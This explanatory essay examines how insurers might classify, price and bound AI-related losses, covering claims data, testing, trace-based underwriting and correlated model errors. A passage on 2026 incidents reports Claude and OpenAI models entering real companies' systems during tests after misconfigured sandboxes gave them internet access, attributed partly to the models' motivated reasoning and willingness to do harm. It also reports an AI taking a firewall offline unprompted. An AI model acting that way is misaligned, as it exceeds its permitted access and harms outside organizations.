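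Carrier Management (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, have instead recommended that insurers treat AI as a separate class of risk, partly because they think it creates new perils. Both sides have commercial reasons for their views, since Chubb sells the existing kinds of insurance and Armilla sells a new one.

The disagreement is partly about whether to classify a loss by the claim or by its cause. If a law firm gives a client bad advice, the client can sue for negligence whether a lawyer or a language model wrote it, so Chubb is right that the claim is familiar. But if the firm has replaced half its junior lawyers with a model, its past claims may be a poor guide to how often it will give bad advice, so an insurer could struggle to set a premium even if it knows which policy applies.

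Even if Chubb is right, not all AI failures count as cyber risks, because many of the familiar claims on its list fall under other types of insurance. But its view weakens the suggestion that AI failures would be harder to insure because insurers have never covered anything like them.

### Hard cases

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable after its chatbot offered a customer a bereavement refund that didn't exist. The loss clearly counts as an AI failure, because nobody had attacked the chatbot and it was still answering customers as usual.

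The case is harder to place in CyberCube's framework. Laux and colleagues list it as an automated decision failure, but the chatbot gave information to a customer who then acted on it, which fits their description of an output generation failure. The choice could matter if an insurer covered one family of failures and excluded the other.

In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL (2026) and the security consultancy S-RM published a report with four AI loss scenarios: payment fraud using deepfakes, an AI-related data breach, a defective output that harms someone outside the company, and an outage at a critical AI provider. According to Hinton, the report doesn't specify which insurance policy would pay for each.

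Deepfake fraud is an attack that uses AI, so it isn't an AI failure. Defective output from a model is an AI failure, unless an attacker caused it by poisoning the model's training data. AXA XL and S-RM warn that such tampering is hard to detect once a model is in use, so a company might never learn whether an attack or an AI failure caused its loss.

A data breach could be an ordinary cyber loss or an AI failure. It is a cyber loss if a thief uses a stolen password to read a chatbot's records, and an AI failure if the chatbot reveals one customer's details in response to another customer's innocent question. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what people asked the system and how it responded. S-RM's Joani Green warns that traditional computer logs may not be enough.

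An outage at an AI provider is usually a cyber risk, because a system has broken down. Hinton describes a similar case handled by Allianz, in which an outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform. AI didn't cause the outage, but the retailer relied on AI to forecast demand and run its warehouses. When staff switched to paper, they picked the wrong products and deliveries were late. Allianz's Michael Daum thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage itself. This was still a cyber loss, though AI made it larger.

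Some interruptions fit neither category. According to Laux and colleagues, Anthropic's Fable 5 model was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal, and it didn't return until July 1. A company that had built a product on the model could have lost income even though no system had broken down or been attacked and the model hadn't harmed the company's customers.

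In several incidents that came to light in 2026, AI models also entered real companies' systems during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four that involved its Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic identified the first three incidents in July, and each affected a different organization. Laux and colleagues describe a similar case in which an OpenAI model entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

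The Gemini and Claude hacking incidents were cyber events for the companies whose systems the models entered, because an outsider had gained access without permission. Recamara (2026) treats them as a cyber insurance matter in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*. If one of those companies brought a claim against a company running the test, the testing company's loss would come from an AI failure, because its own model did the harm and nobody had told it to attack a real company.

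Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists three causes on the operator's side: a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A correct configuration would have kept the models offline, and better-behaved models might have done no damage even with internet access.

A June 2026 incident at an Australian energy utility also had mixed causes. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) reports that an intruder was using AI to get into the utility's systems when the AI knocked a firewall offline without being told to. The outage was the AI's mistake, but the intruder was using the AI to carry out the attack, so the utility's loss still counts as a cyber loss.

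In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and one of their steps was to hijack an AI tool that the exchange used. The theft was a cyber loss because it required an attacker. But if the tool's own behavior helped the thieves, the loss also came partly from what the victim's AI did. CyberCube's framework doesn't clearly classify such a loss. Laux and colleagues list the hijacking of agents among the risks that go beyond cyber, but they put prompt injection, which can be used to hijack an agent, in a family that they associate with cyber and crime.

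Air Canada's refund and the deepfake fraud are easy to tell apart. The refund resulted from the company's own use of AI and involved no attacker, while the fraud needed an attacker but didn't need the victim to use AI. The test intrusions can be divided by classifying each company's loss separately, so that the victims' losses are cyber losses and the operator's liability is an AI failure. That doesn't work for a hijacked AI tool, because the attack and the AI's behavior both contribute to the same company's loss. An insurer that covers only one of these causes would have to decide how much of the loss to pay.

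## Whether AI losses can be estimated from past records

Once an insurer knows which losses a policy covers, it has to estimate what they will cost. It multiplies their frequency (how often they occur) by their severity (how large they are) to get the expected loss. In the imaginary pool of 1,000 firms, a frequency of 1% a year and a severity of $1 million gave an expected loss of $10,000 per firm a year.

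Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims, which works only if future losses resemble past ones. Fire insurers can learn from ten-year-old claims because most of the buildings are still standing and burn in much the same way. But a company's chatbot may run on a different model every few months, so claims involving an older model may be a poor guide to future losses.

### How many claims an estimate takes

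Suppose an insurer covers 300 firms against chatbot mistakes for a year and receives no claims. If each firm had a 1% chance of a claim, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The insurer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but it can't rule out 1% or any lower rate. Under the statistical rule of three, the highest plausible rate after *n* policy-years without a claim is about 3/*n*, where a policy-year is one policy in force for one year.

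At $1 million per claim, the expected loss could range from almost nothing to $10,000 per firm. An insurer can't tell from a record of this length without claims whether to charge $500 or $14,000.

A better estimate takes claims. The random error in a count of claims is roughly the square root of the count, so 100 claims give an error of about 10%. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within a tenth of the true rate, the insurer needs *k* claims, where

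1.96 / √*k* = 0.1, which gives *k* ≈ 384.

If one firm in 100 has a claim each year, 384 claims take 38,400 policy-years. The pool of 1,000 firms would need 38 years.

Now suppose the company behind the chatbots replaces its model every six months, and each version has its own failure rate. The table shows what an insurer could learn about a version before its customers stop using it, if the true failure rate is 1% a year and the number of claims is exactly the average for that rate.

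| Firms insured | Claims in six months | Yearly rates that fit the claims (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 76,800 | 384 | 0.9% to 1.1% |

Even with the largest pool of policyholders, an insurer can't estimate an AI model's losses from past records until the model is being retired. A one-year policy also covers two versions of the model, and the second may not exist yet when the insurer sets the price.

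The insurer could combine claims from older versions, but their average failure rate can differ greatly from the next version's. If it had five years of claims on ten versions, each of which failed 20% less often than the one before, the average rate would be about four times the next version's, and the insurer would charge far too much. If each version had failed 20% more often, the average would be only 42% of the next version's rate, and the insurer would lose money. The insurer could allow for a steady trend once it had seen several versions, but a new model that can make payments as well as answer questions may break that trend.

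Severity can be even harder to estimate, because a few huge losses may make up most of the total. If 99 claims in 100 cost $10,000 and the other costs $10 million, the average claim is $109,900. An insurer that has seen 50 claims has a 60% chance of having seen only small ones, and it would then estimate the average at $10,000. Losses from AI failures vary at least this much. Air Canada's chatbot cost it about C$812, while the jury in the Tesla case awarded $243 million.

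AI failures may also be becoming less frequent but more severe. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that AI agents are becoming more accurate, but that their abilities are growing faster than their reliability and the worst incidents are getting worse. They contrast refund policies invented by AI in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If these trends continue, an insurer could receive fewer claims each year and still charge too little for coverage.

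### What the public records contain

Researchers have few insurance claims to study, so they have turned to public records. In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), they examined 713 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 249 lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation, all involving generative AI. Of the incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, while 150 of the lawsuits (60%) were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

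Most of these cases provide little information about companies that merely use AI. The 150 lawsuits concern how developers built their models, and a deepfake made to deceive people is a misuse of AI by an outsider. Some of the misinformation may have come from chatbot errors rather than deliberate deception, so the 599 incidents could include some AI failures. But *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that companies that use AI "barely register in the data yet".

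Even if all 99 remaining lawsuits were against such companies, an insurer would have about a quarter of the 384 cases it needs to estimate a single rate. Those lawsuits would also involve different failures, such as bias and bad advice, each with its own rate.

The number of lawsuits depends heavily on what researchers count. A March 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the AI insurer Testudo found over 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, almost three times RAND's figure. The report, described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), also found that the yearly number grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, though growth from a very small base can produce such a percentage without many cases.

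### Why incidents are not claims

A longer list of incidents still wouldn't give insurers a loss frequency, which is the number of losses divided by the number of companies that could have had one. MIT's AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, 48% more than the year before. But Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If spending is a fair measure of use, the number of incidents per dollar spent fell by more than 60% that year.

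Spending is a rough measure because prices change and many incidents don't involve companies. Trout and colleagues compare an index of incidents with an index of usage and discuss biases in both.

Incident databases also depend on what people choose to report. Newspapers around the world covered Air Canada's C$812 refund, while a company that privately settled a complaint for $1 million might not appear in any database. RAND cautions that the people who maintain these databases haven't confirmed every incident.

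A company's loss can also differ from what its insurer pays. If Air Canada had held a policy with a $10,000 deductible, its insurer would have paid nothing toward the refund. A company that wins in court may still have large legal bills, which liability insurers often pay. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) recommends incident reports for learning what can go wrong and lawsuits for learning what people may allege, which is a more modest purpose than estimating losses.

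### AI losses in insurers' own files

Insurers' own files don't have most of these problems, since they record how many policies were in force and what each claim cost. Their weakness is the poor labelling that Allianz found. Even a small share of wrongly labelled claims can greatly distort the count of AI claims. For example, if an insurer labelled ten claims as AI and 2,000 as something else, but AI caused just 1% of the 2,000, the true number of AI claims would be 30, three times the recorded number.

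Some labels also overlap. If a facial recognition tool violates someone's privacy, the claim could count as an AI loss, a privacy loss or both. According to Hinton, Allianz is building a system to classify AI claims by their cause across all its types of insurance.

Better labels will help only where an investigator can establish the cause. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. The insurer expects losses to follow the spread of AI after a delay, so there may also be few confirmed claims because companies began to rely on AI only recently.

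Some of the confirmed claims are large. In one, the victim of a truck crash alleges that a driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot. Allianz thinks a case like that could cost the insurance industry about $100 million, the same as 1,000 claims of $100,000 each.

A survey by the broker Gallagher suggests that losses may be more common than the labels imply. One in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. We can't calculate a loss rate from this figure, because the survey counts a respondent with 1,000 customers the same as one with ten. "Linked to AI" could also include deepfake fraud.

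Poor labeling of AI-related claims matters less for existing types of insurance than for new ones. If an insurer sets its professional liability prices from all its past claims, those prices will eventually cover losses from bad AI advice, however the claims are labeled. But if the AI-related claims are poorly labeled, the insurer can't use them to price a separate AI policy or to charge heavy users of AI more than light users.

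### The comparison with early cyber insurance

Cyber insurers also began with hardly any claims data. Insurers often start covering a new risk with low limits, learn from the claims and then offer more cover. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy as at the start.

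They also expect claims data to lose its commercial value quickly. An insurer may accept losses in a new market to learn something its competitors don't know, but it has less reason to do so if that knowledge will be out of date a year later. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI policies and would benefit if insurers relied more on technical testing and less on claims history, which gives older insurers an advantage.

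Cyber insurers' data also goes out of date, as it did during the ransomware surge, but they can change their prices and terms at the next renewal. AI insurers could do the same, or sell shorter policies that end when the customer changes models. Shorter policies would protect the insurer, but customers would have to renegotiate their cover every few months without knowing whether they could still afford it.

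The speed of change is therefore only a difference of degree between AI and cyber risks. They differ more clearly in the number of past claims. The broker Willis had 4,650 claims for its study of how well cyber policies respond, about twelve times the 384 needed for a good estimate of one rate. Willis's claims also cover many kinds of loss and several generations of attacks. Nobody has a comparable collection for AI failures.

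### Testing in place of claims

Insurers can test AI repeatedly before anything goes wrong, which they can't do with most insured risks, such as factory fires. An insurer can put 38,400 questions to a chatbot in a day, and if about 1% of the answers are wrong, it can estimate the error rate to within a tenth of its value. It can run the test again when the model changes.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data". In their approach, the expected loss depends on the probability of a failure, its severity and how much the customer uses the system. Insurers would estimate the probability from tests, using simulated failures in place of past ones. Trout and colleagues compare this with penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to try to break into its computer systems.

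Testing works best for common errors. By the rule of three, a tester needs 3 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that disastrous answers are rarer than one in a million. At that rate, a shop's chatbot that answers 2 million questions a year could still give two disastrous answers in that time. Someone also has to judge whether each test answer is disastrous, which is slow and expensive for millions of answers.

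The test questions must also resemble what customers ask. Even then, the test only measures the error rate, so the insurer still has to estimate how many errors will lead to claims.

### Pricing an agent by its actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called trace-economic underwriting, which tries to link an agent's behavior to financial losses. A trace is the log of what an agent did during a task. The method estimates the expected claim for one customer, one task and one trace, instead of for an AI product as a whole.

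In a worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live customer database. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Sort the actions.** The log contains ten: six that only read files, an edit to the program, a test, the database conversion and a final check.
2. **Score each action for risk.** The score depends on how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the action came and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The method multiplies all this by a number for irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. The edit scores 0.081, the conversion 0.621 and the other eight actions zero.
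3. **Combine the scores.** The formula gives 60% of the weight to the average score (0.070) and 40% to the worst (0.621), so that one dangerous action isn't lost among many safe ones. The result, *R*, is 0.290.
4. **Convert the result into a probability.** The formula is 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − 6*R*)), which gives a 22.1% chance of failure.
5. **Apply the money at stake.** With $29,200 at risk, the expected loss is $6,453. A 5% loading, $50 for administration and a charge for the worst outcomes bring the premium to $12,324.

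The full method also adjusts for the policy's deductible and limit, and for how easily the customer could prove that the agent caused the loss.

Few customers would pay $12,324 to insure a single task with $29,200 at stake. The paper assumes that having a person review a task costs a typical software company about $80, so stopping the agent before it converts the database would make far more sense. The method can also do this, because it scores each action before the agent carries it out.

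Xu and colleagues tested trace-based pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for everyone using the same product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price missed it by $569. But the flat price is easy to improve on, because the simulated customers ranged from firms that let an agent read documents, with $2,000 at stake on average, to firms that used one for financial operations, with $250,000 at stake. Any insurer would charge these firms different prices without looking at a trace.

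The more serious problem is that the losses are synthetic. The simulator gave each task a hidden probability of failure and generated most of the risk scores from it, with some random noise. It then defined the correct price as that probability multiplied by an average loss. The trace-based price came close to the correct price largely because the simulated traces reflected the hidden probability used to set it.

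Real logs are much less informative. Xu and colleagues also scored 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks attempted by AI agents. Given one failed and one successful attempt, the scores identified the failure about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the logs reached only 68%. Failure here also meant not completing the coding task, which often causes no financial loss.

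The method did better at deciding when a person should review a task. On 1,000 of the real logs, reviewing 18.8% of the tasks reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but flagged 51.3% of the tasks. The dollar amounts in this test still came from the paper's rules. An expert accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable but can't show that the amounts are right. Xu and colleagues say that insurers have no closed claims for AI agents to check the amounts against, and they don't present their results as actual insurance rates.

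The mathematics also limits the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task and restricted permissions. The number of past tasks needed for a reliable price grows with the number of features that describe a trace, and for an agent that can do anything, the number of features has no obvious limit.

Insurers get more observations if they count each task an AI agent performs instead of each year, but the number of losses stays the same. If 1,000 firms each give their agents 10,000 tasks a year and ten firms suffer a loss, the insurer has records of 10 million tasks but only ten losses. To learn faster, it would also have to count near misses, such as when an agent deletes a database and the customer restores it from a backup.

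### Which gaps are likely to close

The shortage of labelled claims is probably temporary. Insurers can add a field for AI to their claims forms. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents, which would help small insurers as well as large ones. Claims will also accumulate as more companies rely on AI.

Data on how much AI failures cost should stay useful longer than data on how often they happen. Restoring a deleted database costs about the same whichever model deleted it, and cyber insurers have years of claims for lost data and interrupted business. They know less about what a company might owe for biased or harmful decisions, where one court ruling can change the cost of many claims.

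Tests can measure how often common errors occur each time a model changes. Rare, expensive failures are harder to estimate because tests are unlikely to reveal them and claims accumulate too slowly. This problem will probably last as long as developers keep replacing their models every few months. Cyber insurers also have little data on catastrophes, but they have far more experience of ordinary losses.

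An insurer can still sell cover without knowing the claim rate if it keeps the policy limit low. After 300 policy-years without a claim, the expected annual loss per firm could plausibly be as high as $10,000 on a $1 million policy, but only $1,000 on a $100,000 policy. The insurer could price the smaller policy for the highest plausible claim rate, and many firms would still pay that price.

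## When many AI systems fail together

A $100,000 limit per policy protects an insurer that doesn't know the claim rate, unless one event, like the NotPetya attack in 2017, causes claims under many policies at once. Selling more policies doesn't reduce this accumulation risk. If AI failures carry more of it than cyber incidents do, that is a strong reason for insurers to find them harder to cover.

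### What correlation does to a pool

The correlation between two firms' losses, written ρ, measures how strongly they tend to occur in the same year. It is 0 if a loss at one firm does not change the other's chance of a loss, and 1 if the two always lose together. In the earlier pool of 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million, a correlation of 0.05 means that a loss at one firm raises any other firm's chance of a loss that year from 1% to about 6%.

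To find the variance of the total loss of *n* firms, add each firm's own variance, σ², and then ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ways to match one firm with another. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss:

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Adding firms shrinks the term that contains *n* but doesn't change ρ. With σ = $99,500, ρ = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000, the standard deviation of the average loss is $99,500 × √0.05095, or about $22,500, compared with $3,150 when losses are independent. With 10,000 firms it is about $22,300, and adding more can't bring it below about $22,200. The pool of 1,000 is about as unpredictable as a pool of 20 firms with independent losses.

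The insurer's capital depends on its worst years, which the formula doesn't describe. Suppose that all the correlation comes from a shared failure that happens in one year in 100, and that the expected loss stays at $10,000 per firm. With a correlation of 0.05, about 23% of the firms then have a loss in the bad year and 0.8% in any other year. To survive all but the worst year in 200, the insurer needs $231,000 per firm. Investors have to provide $221,000 of that, and at 10% a year the loading for capital rises from $900 to $22,100.

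| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average loss | Firms with a loss in the bad year | Funds needed per firm | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,150 | No bad year | $19,000 | $13,900 |
| 0.001 | $4,450 | 4% | $41,000 | $16,100 |
| 0.01 | $10,400 | 11% | $109,000 | $22,900 |
| 0.05 | $22,500 | 23% | $231,000 | $35,100 |

The smaller firm in the earlier example would pay at most $21,300, so it stops buying insurance when the correlation reaches about 0.007. At that level, one firm's loss raises another's chance of a loss from 1% to only 1.7%. An insurer would struggle to notice such a small effect in its claims, especially when the event that causes it happens once a century.

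These premiums assume that all bad years are equally bad. If their severity varied (a beta distribution is a common way to model this), a correlation of 0.05 would require roughly $140,000 per firm and a premium of about $26,000, at which the smaller firm still wouldn't buy.

### Where the correlation could come from

The simplest cause of simultaneous AI failures is an outage. When an AI provider's service goes down, every company that relies on it loses access at the same moment. That is usually a cyber loss, and insurers can use the same waiting periods they use for cloud outages.

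A flaw in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many companies build products, can do harm while those products keep running. Suppose a new version of a model misreads refund policies that contain exceptions. Every shop that uses the model starts promising refunds the shop doesn't owe, and weeks may pass before anyone notices. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that insurers have no outside trigger, such as a named storm, for this kind of event and no obvious scale for its severity.

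Leung and colleagues apply six criteria, condensed from Berliner's, to eight AI risks. They rate hallucination as insurable on all six, but dependence on a few foundation models fails three: independence, a bounded maximum loss and an affordable premium. They call this dependence the only genuinely new insurability problem in their survey. Any one insurer's loss is limited to the sum of its policy limits, so "unbounded" is too strong, but 1,000 policies with limits of $1 million each still add up to $1 billion.

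When businesses share an AI model, their losses become correlated if something changes the error rate for all of them in the same period, such as a faulty update. Sharing the model isn't enough by itself. If 1,000 shops use a chatbot that gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million, at random, their losses are still independent.

How long a flaw lasts depends partly on where the model runs. A provider can fix a model on its own servers for all customers at once, but each company that downloaded a model has to replace its own copy. In Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Matthew Berninger of the broker Marsh McLennan compares a hosted model to a store that may be closed when you need it. He says that if you download a model with a bug in it, "you just brought that in your house".

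Property insurers limit how much they can lose in a single event by spreading their policies across regions and industries. Lockton Re and Armilla argue that this gives too little protection when customers in different regions and industries run nearly identical AI (reported in Si, 2026, *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*). An insurer could instead limit how many of its customers depend on any one model. It would first have to find out which models they use, including those built into software they bought.

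An insurer could check whether its clients share a supplier and still miss the risk that different models have similar flaws. Two banks might buy loan-screening systems from unrelated vendors that trained them on similar records, and both systems might wrongly reject the same kind of applicant.

### The Zurich and St. Gallen study

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on November 23, 2026, is most distinctive for its concern about similar flaws in separate systems. It calls dependence on a common provider, model or infrastructure "concentration", and similar failures in separate systems "correlation". Both would raise ρ in the formula above.

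The fullest account of the method comes from Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. Researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. The joint team then sorted AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
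- losses with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the system reached its decision
- systemic losses whose scale and causes hardly anyone could determine in advance.

A risk can move from one zone to another as companies adopt more AI or get better at controlling it.

The report's main finding is that buying AI from several suppliers doesn't necessarily protect a company. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) explains that similar flaws may stay hidden until complaints, claims and lawsuits pile up at different companies. They would therefore take longer to appear than an outage, and an insurer might renew the same policies several times before seeing a pattern.

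The study argues that AI failures are correlated but doesn't measure the correlation. Netzwoche notes that the study's four zones are purely conceptual and have no failure probabilities. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) adds that the study doesn't measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Almost three quarters of the people interviewed for the study worked for the insurer that helped write it. They probably know a lot about claims, but they aren't independent sources on whether insurers face a new problem.

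The report also uses the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example of shared dependence. That outage came from a single supplier and didn't involve AI, so it isn't evidence that separate AI systems fail in the same way.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

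Some of this agreement comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would also fool people. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a test of 38 more recent models on ten sets of questions. They also used a compression program to detect patterns that two models' writing had in common. On their scale for shared errors, 0 means two models share wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they share every one. The pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 on this scale, and the pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086.

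Choosing very different models was associated with about half as much shared error. The score was almost the same whether or not two models' answers had similar meanings (0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least), so an insurer couldn't judge diversity just by reading a few answers.

Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of asking several models and taking the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Even if law firms in Bogotá relied on different models, their clients could receive the same bad advice.

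The pattern also appears in programs written by AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by human programmers also tended to fail together.

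The highest published correlation between AI models' errors, an average of 0.77, needs the most careful interpretation. It comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which three older models forecast 568 events. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the models forecast the same events, their errors would be correlated even if they had no flaw in common. For example, if two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

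Mistakes in the tests can also inflate the figures. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of these, every model chose the same answer, which was marked wrong because of an error in the test.

### From shared mistakes to shared losses

An insurer can't put any of these figures into the formula as ρ. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If they give the same answer in 60% of those cases, they share a wrong answer on 0.6% of all questions. For two insured firms to lose money, their customers would also have to ask one of those questions, act on the answer, suffer a loss and make a claim. The experiments make it unlikely that different models fail independently, but they don't show whether ρ is 0.0001, where the table above has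 a working market, or 0.05, where it has none.

Of the experiments, a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closest to an insurable loss. Each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the models may have correctly ranked them low. But if the models shared a bias against older applicants, the same people could have grounds to sue all 20 employers.

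More accurate models should cause fewer losses, which lowers an insurer's expected claims. But accurate models have also been found to share more errors, so a larger proportion of the remaining losses may occur together, which raises the amount insurers add to premiums to cover the cost of holding capital. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

Developers may be able to make AI systems less likely to fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. Models can therefore be equally accurate without making the same mistakes. However, a company choosing a model has little reason to care whether others use the same one, since it gains from having the best model and its insurer bears the cost if they all fail together.

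### The view that AI adds no new single point of failure

Analysts at Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, are less worried. In a talk that Actuarial Review covered, they argued that AI alone doesn't create the single points of failure that matter in catastrophe models, meaning shared technologies whose failure could disrupt many companies. Instead, they expected AI to make cyber events more frequent and more severe. Two leading modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed. In their view, companies weren't using AI widely enough, or earning enough of their revenue with it, for an AI failure to disrupt many of them.

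The talk dates from 2025, and this part of the argument weakens as companies hand more of their work to AI. In 2026 CyberCube made failures of AI suppliers a separate family in its framework. The objection is also about disruption. A foundation model that gives bad advice to thousands of companies' customers could cause many liability claims without interrupting anyone's business, so it wouldn't be a single point of failure in this sense.

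A better reason for doubt is that cyber insurers already face the same kinds of accumulation. Companies share cloud providers and security software, as the Amazon and CrowdStrike outages showed. They also share flawed software, and in this respect cyber risk may be worse than AI risk. A criminal who finds a hole in a popular program can quickly attack thousands of companies, while a flaw in an AI model harms only companies whose customers or employees happen to run into it.

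On the other side, some researchers think that cyber catastrophes have a lower ceiling than other disasters because companies can usually reverse the damage, for instance by restoring data. Guy Carpenter's Jess Fung suggested that this may be less true of language models. ChatGPT reportedly told a user in Norway that he had murdered his own children, and by Fung's account OpenAI could block the false statement but not erase it from the data. That is a single case, though, and slow discovery seems more dangerous to an insurer than incomplete repair, because a biased model could produce claims for years before anyone noticed, whereas an outage is obvious within minutes.

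Zurich's paper *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* recommends looking at AI the way Zurich and Marsh McLennan had looked at cyber risks, which they divided into those that private insurers can absorb, those that need public help and those beyond commercial insurance. AI and cyber therefore both have an uninsurable extreme. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI losses or among cyber losses well enough to tell which is higher.

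### Ways to bound the loss

Insurers can cover correlated losses if they keep the worst year small enough. The cheapest way is to set a lower limit for losses from a shared failure. In the earlier pool with a correlation of 0.05, 231 firms have a loss in the bad year, about 224 of them because of the shared failure. If the policy pays up to $1 million for ordinary losses but only $200,000 for those from a shared failure, the bad year costs $52.5 million instead of $231 million. The premium falls from $35,100 to about $15,600, and the smaller firm would again buy the policy.

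The firms hit by the shared failure then bear $800,000 each. The clause also has to define a shared failure. It could name an outage at a provider or a faulty version of a model, but if unrelated models have similar flaws, there is no common event to name, and the insurer might have to pay the full limit on every claim. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to adopt clauses of this kind, or to exclude failures at a provider outright, before any larger scheme appears.

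Pools spread the loss over more capital. Several insurers can contribute to a joint fund, or companies in one industry can set up an insurer they own together. By the formula, though, combining ten pools of 1,000 firms that all depend on the same models reduces the standard deviation only from $22,500 to $22,300. A pool helps more if it also holds unrelated risks, such as storms, or if it saves money in quiet years. But at $5,000 per firm a year, the 1,000 firms would need 44 years to save the $221 million that investors would otherwise provide, and the bad year could come well before then. Leung and colleagues think company-owned insurers are most plausible in industries whose members use AI in similar ways, but those members are also the most likely to fail together.

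With a catastrophe bond, investors lend money at a high rate of interest, and the insurer keeps the money if a specified disaster happens. The money is therefore already in place when the disaster comes. Hurricane insurers have used these bonds for decades, and many pay out on a measurable trigger, such as wind speed, without waiting for claims. For AI, the trigger might be an outage of more than 24 hours at a named provider. If the provider stayed online but its model gave bad advice, the bond would pay nothing, however large the claims. A bond could instead pay according to the insurer's actual losses, but investors would then have to price a risk that insurers themselves can't estimate. Insurers have sold catastrophe bonds for cyber risk since 2023 but none for AI, which Leung and colleagues attribute to the lack of a suitable trigger.

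A government can bear losses that would exhaust private capital. Under the US terrorism scheme, set up after the September 2001 attacks, the government pays part of insurers' losses above a threshold once it has certified an act of terrorism. Cueto reports that the Zurich and St. Gallen study mentions terrorism and natural catastrophe schemes as general examples of the support that especially large AI losses might need. Zurich would benefit if taxpayers covered the worst losses, though its report also warns that insurance can't absorb every systemic loss.

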